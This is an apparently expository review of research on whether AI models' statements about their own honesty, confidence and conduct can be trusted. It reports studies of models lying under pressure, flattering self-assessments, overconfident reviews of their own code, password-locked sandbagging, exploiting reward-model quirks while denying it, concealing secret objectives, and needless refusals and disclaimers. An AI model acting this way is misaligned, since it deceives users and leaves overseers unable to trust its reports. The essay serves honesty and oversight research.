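Many tests that developers have described as tests of honesty only count true answers, so a model can do better on them by knowing more. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty separately. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has three steps:

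1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement about the fact would be useful, such as writing a press statement.
2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without the pressure, to find out what it believes. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions as a check.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply gives, and a program compares the answers.

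A model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief is false. If the true poverty rate was 11.4%, a model that believes it was 9% and says so under pressure is honest but inaccurate. A model that believes the correct figure but says 4% is lying, though it still counts as accurate because its belief is true.

According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), some prompts pressure a model to be dishonest by asking it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by a falsehood it has already told.

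Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues avoid the question by treating a belief as an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. If its answers are inconsistent, they record no belief and don't count a lie. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the automatic labels 83.6% of the time.

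In a test of 30 models, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Models that took more computing power to train had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A developer who reported only accuracy could therefore present a less honest model as an improvement.

The benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, so a model can raise it by avoiding the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 73%, but no model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have evaded the question or had no consistent belief in at least about 27% of the examples. The benchmark also doesn't count lies of omission.

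Telling a model to be honest makes it somewhat more honest, as oaths do with people. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to answer honestly and truthfully, the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models rose by about 12 and 9 percentage points, but both models still lied in many examples.

These scores are mainly of historical interest because developers have released several generations of models since early 2025. The test is still useful, and Blandfort and Pawar used its prompts with much newer models.

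### Asking models to predict what they will do

MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict such behaviour in themselves. They compared models' predictions with their measured behaviour in nine evaluations. These covered demographic bias, exam accuracy, giving in to a user who is wrong, exploiting a badly designed scoring rule, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking a company's rules, handing a customer over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail when the model's goals are threatened.

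The twelve entries came from nine models. Six small or medium-sized models had one entry each. Three leading models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had two each, one with step-by-step reasoning switched off and one with a little reasoning.

One evaluation compares how often a model gives way to a user with how often it predicts it would. The model answers an exam question correctly, and a user insists that another answer is right. The researchers count how often the model abandons its correct answer in each subject. They also describe the situation to the model and ask in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. If the model could predict its own behavior, it would give higher numbers for subjects in which it gives way more often. Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject, although it did give way, and more often in some subjects than in others.

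The correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged +0.04 across all the evaluations. Sorting situations into a riskier half and a safer half with predictions this weak would place about 52% of the riskier ones correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. For lying under pressure, the correlation was +0.08.

One explanation is that the descriptions were too vague, so the researchers showed each model the exact test questions and asked what it would do. The average correlation rose to +0.24, which looks like modest self-knowledge.

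### What the comparisons rule out

A model could make that prediction without knowing anything about itself. It might recognise a question that would tempt any AI assistant, just as someone can guess that a driver will be tempted to speed on an empty road without ever having met her. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared models' predictions about themselves with several others:

| Basis of the prediction | All evaluations | Lying under pressure |
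|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Its answer about itself, with the exact questions | +0.24 | +0.20 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | +0.28 | +0.37 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact questions | +0.35 | +0.17 |
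| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.73 |

Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself leaves the rest of the question unchanged. If models had private knowledge of themselves, this change should have made their predictions worse. When the models could see the exact questions, their predictions were about as good as before, and the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance.

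The average of other models' answers about themselves did better still, at +0.35. This comparison is slightly unfair, because averaging several answers removes some of their random errors. A fairer test compares one model's answers with its own behaviour and with the behaviour of other models. Honest answers should fit the model's own behaviour much better, but the correlations were +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

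The researchers also showed models their own measured record and asked them to predict the rest of their behaviour. Their predictions correlated with that behaviour at +0.19, while those of Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached +0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 might have been a better analyst, so the researchers also had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. Seeing a record improved the models' predictions, but they were no better at using their own record than another model's.

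The measured behaviour of other models was the best predictor of a model's behaviour, which shows that much of what a model does depends on the situation. Where all models behave alike, self-knowledge adds little to the prediction. Only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in exam accuracy was specific to individual models, compared with about 97% in one of the rule-breaking evaluations. Self-report also failed to predict behaviour in that evaluation (+0.01), although a long interaction with a customer may be hard to predict even for a model with accurate self-knowledge.

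A model's poor predictions of its own behavior might come from concealment rather than ignorance. To allow for this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey method in which a model reports only how many items on a list it would do. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the embarrassing item gives an estimate of how often the model would do it. This didn't improve the predictions. When they used slang to ask about misusing tools and added that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick gave informative answers, but the same wording didn't work on other models. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate concealment.

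The leading models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models'. The difference in correlation was +0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible.

### Flattering answers

Naming the model in the question changed the answers, mostly by making them more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they could see the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher, so they weren't simply giving lower numbers for themselves. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves a little less confidence than the comparisons they had planned.

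When models predicted from a description how often they would lie under pressure, their predictions were 34 percentage points too low on average. Since a predicted rate can't be below zero, they must have lied at least 34% of the time on average, in cases where they had shown that they knew the truth. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2025 scores, but it suggests that lying under pressure is still common among newer models.

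When shown the exact questions, the models overestimated their own lying by 15 points. They still rated themselves as more honest than AI agents in general, whose lying they estimated to be 13 points higher than their own.

A listener could correct for a constant bias by adding 15 points to every answer about harmful behaviour, but this wouldn't help them tell which situations lead the model to misbehave.

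### Training a model on its own record

Developers could try to train models to predict their own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, mainly a bias towards answering "yes" whatever the question. All four got better at predicting this bias on new kinds of question. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between predicted and actual bias rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

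However, the training also changed the bias, so Qwen2.5-72B's predictions after training fitted its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). A developer could train it again on a record of its new behaviour, but that might change its behaviour again.

The researchers conclude that a trained model may partly describe how it behaved before training. This doesn't always happen. In their results, Llama's behaviour changed the most, but its predictions fitted its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). Either way, a developer has to measure the model again after training to know whether its description is right.

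A model can also learn to predict its answer to a single question without learning how it tends to behave. An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), showed that models can learn to predict features of their own next response. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated that training on Llama, its success rate at these predictions rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its broader self-reports rose only from +0.18 to +0.19.

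The study was also limited to nine public tests and allowed the models little or no reasoning. Some of the safest models never misbehaved in certain tests, so there was no pattern for them to predict. The researchers couldn't tell whether models recognised the tests and behaved better because of it. Three of the 13 results they had predicted did not appear in the final data, though their main conclusions didn't depend on those three.

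### Self-descriptions compared across 25 models

Blandfort and Pawar mostly examined whether a model can predict the situations in which it will misbehave. Someone choosing between chatbots instead wants to know whether the one that describes itself as more careful than the others actually is.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-reports with their behaviour. He wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times. From the answers he derived five self-reported traits, including caution and wordiness. He then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

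Across the five traits, models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The people's ratings and the language models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.51 on average, so outsiders could see the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but the sample was only 25 models, so even this could be due to chance. A model's description of its wordiness also hardly predicted how many words it wrote (0.12).

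The models described themselves in nearly the same way each time. This consistency is much weaker evidence than a witness's consistency over two hours of testimony, because a language model can repeat a description it learned in training whether or not the description is accurate.

Contreras didn't measure honesty, so his results don't directly show whether a model's claim to be honest is evidence that it is. But they make it less likely that models' descriptions of their own character are accurate in general. He suggests that training teaches models to present themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making them behave that way.

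### Evidence that models' statements do predict behaviour

Other research gives more support to models' descriptions of themselves. Betley and colleagues argued in *Tell Me about Yourself* (2025) that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) looks for the simplest conditions under which this awareness appears.

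Suppose a developer trains an assistant to choose risky bets, and it then calls itself a risk-taker without having seen any description of its new habit. It can't have copied this from the usual descriptions of assistants as cautious, so the training must have affected both its choices and its description of them. This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's results, because a strong tendency that a developer deliberately trained in may be much easier for a model to describe than the small differences between ordinary assistants.

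A model's reports about its own honesty are harder to assess than its reports about risk-taking, because a model that has learned to deceive people may also deceive them about being deceptive. Its claim to be honest would therefore still be weak evidence, but an admission that it is deceptive would be much stronger evidence.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' stated preferences predict some of their later behaviour very well. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked five leading models to choose between every pair of 72 possible recipients of a donation, and then tested the models in separate conversations:

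- When a user asked which of two recipients to give money to, the models recommended the ones they had said they preferred. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98.
- The models refused to advise more often when the choice involved recipients they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.
- When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. One showed some sign of the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect.
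- On longer tasks that required several steps, preferences made no detectable difference.

The results get weaker as the behaviour becomes less like the original question. Saying that you prefer one charity and advising someone to give to it are nearly the same act, so we'd expect a high correlation. Slama and colleagues didn't check whether another model's preferences would have predicted the advice equally well. If all five models prefer the same recipients, the correlations don't show that each model's answers contain information specific to that model.

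The lack of an effect on longer tasks may not generalize. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how persistently models worked on such a task depended on who would receive the donation.

More recent work has also found gaps between models' stated preferences and their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports such a gap, even though a simple ranking of each model's preferences predicted 94% of its other stated choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models played three games in which their own payoff conflicted with the interests of others. Their stated preferences showed more concern for other players and the environment than their choices did. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that part of such gaps may come from the questions, because many studies force models to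 choose between two options.

The most relevant favourable evidence is in an appendix to the MASK paper. Ren and colleagues had models choose between many outcomes, including ten honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash inside, and ten dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that valued the honest acts more highly lied less under pressure. The correlation between valuing honesty and lying was −0.52 in one version of the analysis and stronger in the main version.

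If models split evenly on both measures, a correlation of that size would mean that about 76% of the more honest models expressed a strong preference for honest acts, compared with 24% of the less honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3. This doesn't contradict Blandfort and Pawar's finding, because a model could correctly report that it is more honest than other models without being able to predict which situations would lead it to lie.

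But choosing honest acts over many alternatives is different from saying "I am honest", because the choices can show how strongly a model prefers honesty, while nearly every assistant will make the claim. The correlation also comes from a fairly small number of models that developers had not trained to do well on this list. If developers started using the list to advertise their models, they could train a model to choose the honest acts without making it more truthful.

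### Honesty scores that developers publish

A developer can also report a score for its model's honesty, usually in a technical document released with the model. This score is more specific than "I am honest" and easier for others to check. But, like a publisher's figures for its own integrity test, it comes from a company that gains from a good result.

A model's developer may have measured its accuracy instead of its honesty. Ren and colleagues cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic, which makes Claude, described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models provide "accurate and factual information".

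Choosing which results to publish can also make a score misleading without anyone stating a falsehood. Suppose an honest model has an 80% chance of doing well on any one honesty test and a dishonest model has a 30% chance. If an outside tester chooses one test in advance, a good result is about 2.7 times as likely from an honest model as from a dishonest one, so a reader who began 50% confident that the model was honest should move to 73%. If the developer instead runs three independent tests and publishes only the best result, that result will be good 99% of the time for an honest model and 66% of the time for a dishonest one. A good result is then only 1.5 times as likely from an honest model, and the reader should move only to 60%.

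An outside tester can prevent this by giving every developer's model the same test and publishing all the results. Ren and colleagues also keep 500 of their examples secret. If a model lied in 20% of the public examples but 45% of the secret ones, its training probably included the public ones.

Outside testing has weaknesses too. A model that recognises a test, whoever runs it, may behave better than it does with customers. Testers also don't always name the models they examined. Slama and colleagues withheld the names because they were studying a method rather than comparing products, so customers can't use their results to choose between chatbots.

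Many testers also use language models to grade other models' responses, which can reintroduce the problems of self-report. Contreras found that models' descriptions of how well they adapt to users and engage with them correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language models but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant. If it is real, the graders may share the models' idea of a good assistant, and a tester who used only language models as graders would have concluded that the models described themselves fairly well.

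## What AI models say about particular answers and errors

If a model attaches a confidence to each of a thousand answers, or reports after each one whether it broke an instruction, it makes a thousand separate claims, and a researcher who knows the facts can count how many were right. Repeating "I am honest" gives the researcher nothing new to check. Models may also be better at reporting on particular answers than on their behaviour in general. Blandfort and Pawar found that models can hardly predict their general behaviour, but a model reporting on one answer has the question and its own reply available.

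### How researchers measure calibration

A single answer can't refute "I am 80% sure", but a few hundred can. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and researchers group the answers by stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points too low |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | None |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points too high |

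The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of answers:

(20 × 10 + 30 × 0 + 50 × 15) ÷ 100 = 9.5 percentage points

The model's average confidence is 83.5% and 78% of its answers are correct, so its overconfidence is only 5.5 points. This figure is a difference between averages, so answers with too little confidence cancel out some of those with too much.

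The calibration error depends on how researchers divide the answers into groups, so many of them also report the Brier score. To calculate it, they write the confidence as a fraction, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, square the result, and average over all the answers. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer adds 0.81 to the total at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says "25%" scores 0.1875 on average.

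The Brier score measures more than calibration. A source that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24, which is worse than the random guesser's score.

### How overconfident the models are

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied whether language models could estimate the "probability that I know" the answer to a question. They showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, according to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Many later studies have studied the confidence that models state in words, partly because outsiders often can't see the probabilities inside commercial models.

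*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan set in advance. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where they got about 59% right, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

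The researchers varied the difficulty of a question without changing its topic. They told models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the age at which that person would die and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They took the true chance from American life tables. The models were 34.2% confident that their guess was within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% confident that it was within 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0%.

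Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. A likely reason is that confidence changes with difficulty, but not enough. Between the hardest and easiest versions of the task, the true chance rose by 82 points while the models' confidence rose by only 46. A user can't fix the problem by subtracting nine points from every confidence rating, because that would make the underconfident ratings even less accurate.

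On the same task, models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15 for the others. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true chance, at 0.94 compared with 0.48 for the others. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested some newer ones. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that developers couldn't train on them. Some required arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for an exact word from a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A human volunteer answered them too, with internet access and one minute per question.

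| Source | Share correct | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 6.9 points | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 8.6 points | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 5.3 points | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 77% | 6.7 points | 0.117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 34.4 points | 0.367 |

The best models did about as well as the volunteer, but five of the 15 had worse Brier scores than a random guesser who always says "25%". The two Gemini models in the table are from the same company and generation, yet one had four times the calibration error of the other, so a user can't infer a model's calibration from its maker or age.

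ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is thin, since the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 differed by less than each varied between runs. The volunteer is a better example of the same point, having the smallest calibration error although eight of the models answered more questions correctly.

Small models' stated confidence can be much less reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A stated confidence of 100% from such a model is therefore almost no evidence that its answer is correct.

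### Models that judge their own programming work

The gap can be far larger on long tasks. Kaddour and colleagues had three models try to solve 100 difficult programming problems. A second copy of each model then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
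| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These estimates might still be useful if the models gave higher ones to successes than to failures, because a user could then learn to read "90%" as "40%". Researchers can test this by pairing a success with a failure and checking which got the higher estimate. Guessing would rank the success higher 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 Codex did so about 58% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 about 55% and Gemini 3 Pro about 51%. Even after correcting for the overconfidence, a user would therefore learn very little about which work to accept.

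Asking reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped. With the usual instructions, they gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of being correct, compared with 45% when asked to look for bugs first. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the change lowered estimates equally for correct and failed solutions. The other two models seemed to get better at telling them apart, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

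Consulting several models is less of a safeguard than it seems. Before seeing any solution, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### What training changes

Developers commonly train a reasoning model by giving it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from this reward:

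reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Here correctness is 1 or 0. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60%, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest average that any stated confidence gives.

The model gets no reward for giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a 0% chance that it is right, even though that would be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states that chance, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The reward is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its chance correctly.

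The researchers tried this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error was 37 points after ordinary training and 3 points after training with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63% and 62% respectively.

The model was wrong on 38% of the questions, even though its calibration error was only 3 points. The error was small because the model's stated confidence had come down to match its accuracy. That confidence also gave some indication of which answers were wrong. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time.

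Its calibration also carried over only partly to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike those in its training, the error was 21 points, compared with 40 before any of this training and 46 after ordinary training.

A model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would be 20 points overconfident on questions it got right only 42% of the time. To stay calibrated when the subject changes, a model has to identify which of its answers are doubtful. A calibration figure for questions like the user's own is therefore more useful than a better figure for different questions.

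Rewarding calibration doesn't always work, either. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a lightly tuned attempt to train a larger model, Qwen3-14B, with a similar reward. The model's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Another form of training reduced the same model's calibration error to about 3 points, again on the kind of question it had trained on.

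### Training models to admit what they did

A model can also report on its own conduct, for example by saying "I broke the instruction" or "my last answer was false." Admissions tend to be more credible than boasts, but a model that has learned to hide its faults won't admit them. Developers have therefore tried to train models to confess.

In 2025 Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) explain in *Split Personality Training* that the reward for honesty in the confession is separate from the reward for the task. Suppose a model earns 10 points by cheating on a task and can earn 2 more by confessing honestly. It gets the highest total, 12, by cheating and admitting it. If a single score covered both the task and the confession, the model might lose the 10 points by admitting that it cheated, and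 it would learn not to admit it.

According to Dietz and colleagues, the confessions missed little misbehaviour. But a model that confessed after every answer would miss nothing, so a listener also needs to know how often a model confesses to things it didn't do.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, measured both. They made two short conversations from each of 385 school-level questions, one with a correct answer from the assistant and one with a false answer. In each conversation, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies truthfully. GPT-4.1, trained on these 770 conversations, learned to make occasional mistakes and to admit them.

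The researchers then gave the model longer jobs with a secret objective, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and told it not to reveal the objective. Before the training, it always denied having one. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted having one, and it falsely claimed one at most 1% of the time when it had none. Its F1 score of 0.98, which combines misses and false admissions, implies that it missed roughly 3% or 4% of the secret objectives. When asked for details, it gave between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the job.

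A model could also confess to something minor to hide something worse. Li and colleagues tested this by giving a model an innocent objective to mention if it let slip that it had a secret one. In three of the four jobs, the model revealed as much about its real objective as before.

The training seems to have taught honesty more than accuracy. In one variation, the researchers used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. After they trained it to call those wrong answers true, as it presumably believed they were, it confessed to many secret objectives. It mostly did not confess after they trained it to correctly call the answers false.

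However, the model got its secret objectives from written instructions, and the training made it less likely to follow such instructions when they conflicted with a user's request (61% of the time, down from 72%). It may therefore have admitted its objectives partly because it had become less obedient. A model that had picked up a bad goal during training might admit it less readily, or be unable to describe it.

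Researchers at Anthropic got more modest results with a wider range of lies. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Claude in five situations where they are often dishonest, one of them based on the pressure prompts of Ren and colleagues. The most effective training taught the model to answer honestly when a user encouraged it to deceive. This raised the average share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Even with both, over a third of the responses were dishonest. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose the situations for the lies the models told in them.

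In one case, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do mathematics badly unless the question came with a password. They then had the model write the user's next message in the conversation. In these messages, the model called 77% of its wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones.

### A separate reviewer inside the model

Dietz and colleagues use an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. They keep it off while the model answers a question, so it can't affect the answer, then switch it on and ask the model to review what it wrote.

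They tested the adapter on a version of Llama 3.3 that had learned to exploit invented quirks in a scoring system, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. An outsider wouldn't recognize a stray population figure as a sign of this. Without the adapter, the model did not admit to exploiting the quirks. With it, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others. Its written reviews often named the quirk, which suggests it was drawing on what it had learned.

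An ordinary Llama model, which knew nothing about the quirks, reviewed the same kind of answer for comparison. The results from three studies of admissions can all be expressed as likelihood ratios:

| Reviewer | Flags a real fault | Flags when there is none | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 after training (Li and colleagues) | About 96% | At most 1% | At least 96 |
| Llama with the adapter (Dietz and colleagues) | 96.6% | 4.7% | 21 |
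| Ordinary Llama (Dietz and colleagues) | 46.1% | 1.7% | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 77% | 40% | 1.9 |

A flag from the ordinary Llama was slightly stronger evidence that an answer was faulty than a flag from the model with the adapter, but the absence of a flag was better evidence that an answer was sound when it came from the model with the adapter. If half of the answers are faulty, about 3% of the answers that model doesn't flag are faulty, compared with 35% for the ordinary Llama.

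Dietz and colleagues tried several wordings of the request and reported the best result for each version, which probably makes the figures look slightly better than they should. Wang and colleagues also tried training models to adopt an honest personality and found that simpler methods worked better. The two studies used different models and tests, so it is too early to say how widely the adapter would work.

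### False confessions

Models sometimes confess to faults they don't have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a comparison model with no implanted fault. It still gave a specific and alarming account of its goals, centred on increasing engagement and collecting data, and the details depended largely on what the question asked about. In models with implanted faults, the rate of confession varied greatly with the wording of the question.

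When a fault is rare, even a low rate of false confessions can make most confessions false. Suppose that a model has a secret objective in one conversation in 1,000, and that it admits this in 96% of those conversations but also falsely confesses in 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would make 96 true confessions and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its confessions would be true. An investigator could still use them to decide which conversations to read first.

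Researchers can also be wrong about whether a model is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it or may say it out of habit, and in neither case would it be lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that others had trained to conceal things, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

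The researchers therefore trained 13 new models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. For example, one writes in its reasoning that the user is female, but tells her that it doesn't know her gender. Lie detectors that used a model's internal activity or word probabilities were right between 50% and 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A detector that read the reasoning was right 82% of the time, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie. If a model denies lying and its reasoning isn't available, outsiders can't yet be very confident about whether it lied.

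### Whether rewarded admissions are still evidence

People usually believe an admission because the speaker seems to have nothing to gain by it. Training that rewards admissions gives the model something to gain, so that reason no longer applies. What happens to the evidence then depends on what exactly the training rewards. Suppose that a model breaks an instruction in 10% of its answers:

| Training | Admits a real breach | Admits when there was none | Chance of a breach after an admission | Chance of a breach after a denial |
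|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for admissions | 20% | 0.5% | 82% | 8% |
| Reward for every admission | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1% |
| Reward for true reports only | 95% | 2% | 84% | 0.6% |

A model rewarded for every admission learns to confess regardless of what it did, so its confessions are weak evidence of a breach. Rewarding only true reports leaves its admissions about as credible as they were before the training, but makes its denials much more credible because the model now admits most breaches.

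To reward only true reports, a developer needs someone who can tell which ones are true. Telling is easy for school questions but hard for a model's private aims, which are what people most want confessions about. The value of those confessions depends on whether honesty learned on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. Li and colleagues' results are encouraging because their training conversations contained no secret objectives.

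### Accurate reports and their causes

A report can be accurate without being caused by the thing it describes. Suppose a man can't feel his blood pressure but says it is high whenever he has had a bad day at work. He is usually right, because bad days raise it. If he starts taking medicine that lowers it, he will still say it is high after a bad day, whereas a home monitor would register the change. A report can also be caused by the thing it describes and still be inaccurate, for example if the monitor always reads ten points too high.

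In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) make the same distinction for AI models. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both.

One way to look for introspection is to compare a model with outside observers, as Blandfort and Pawar did. Binder and colleagues (2024) found in *Looking Inward* that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. But Song and colleagues (2025) tested models' judgements about language and argued that similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage, so a model may predict itself best just because no other model is as similar to it.

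Jack Lindsey (2025) injected artificial patterns of activity into models while they were running and asked them to detect the change. Because the experimenter decides when to inject a pattern, a model that detects it reliably can't just be repeating what it has learned to say about itself. Kaddour and colleagues describe Lindsey's evidence as showing a limited but functional awareness of internal states.

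Atkinson and colleagues compared the parts of a model that produce its choices with the parts that produce its descriptions of them. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. A character choosing a washing machine, for example, might care a lot about noise and little about price. The researchers set these preferences at random and never stated them, so the model had to learn them from examples of choices and couldn't describe them correctly from common sense alone. In separate conversations, they asked it how much weight it had given to each feature.

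The model learned to make good choices before it could describe them accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' preferences, but its descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe anything.

The researchers then made 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one described its choices accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to describing. The average similarity between these two patterns of contribution was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means the patterns were identical.

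They checked this by switching off everything except the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the effect on the other task remained. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that choosing and describing depended on shared parts in the accurate models.

The method can't yet show whether a particular model should be believed, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap. If each group's scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen accurate model would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose description is right but comes from somewhere else. They tested only simple, artificial preferences.

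Models' stated confidence also seems partly ungrounded. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have well-calibrated internal information about whether their answers are right, but that the internal signal for the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it (the cosine similarity is below 0.04, where 1 would mean the two signals pointed the same way). In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of components and substantially improved calibration by intervening on them.

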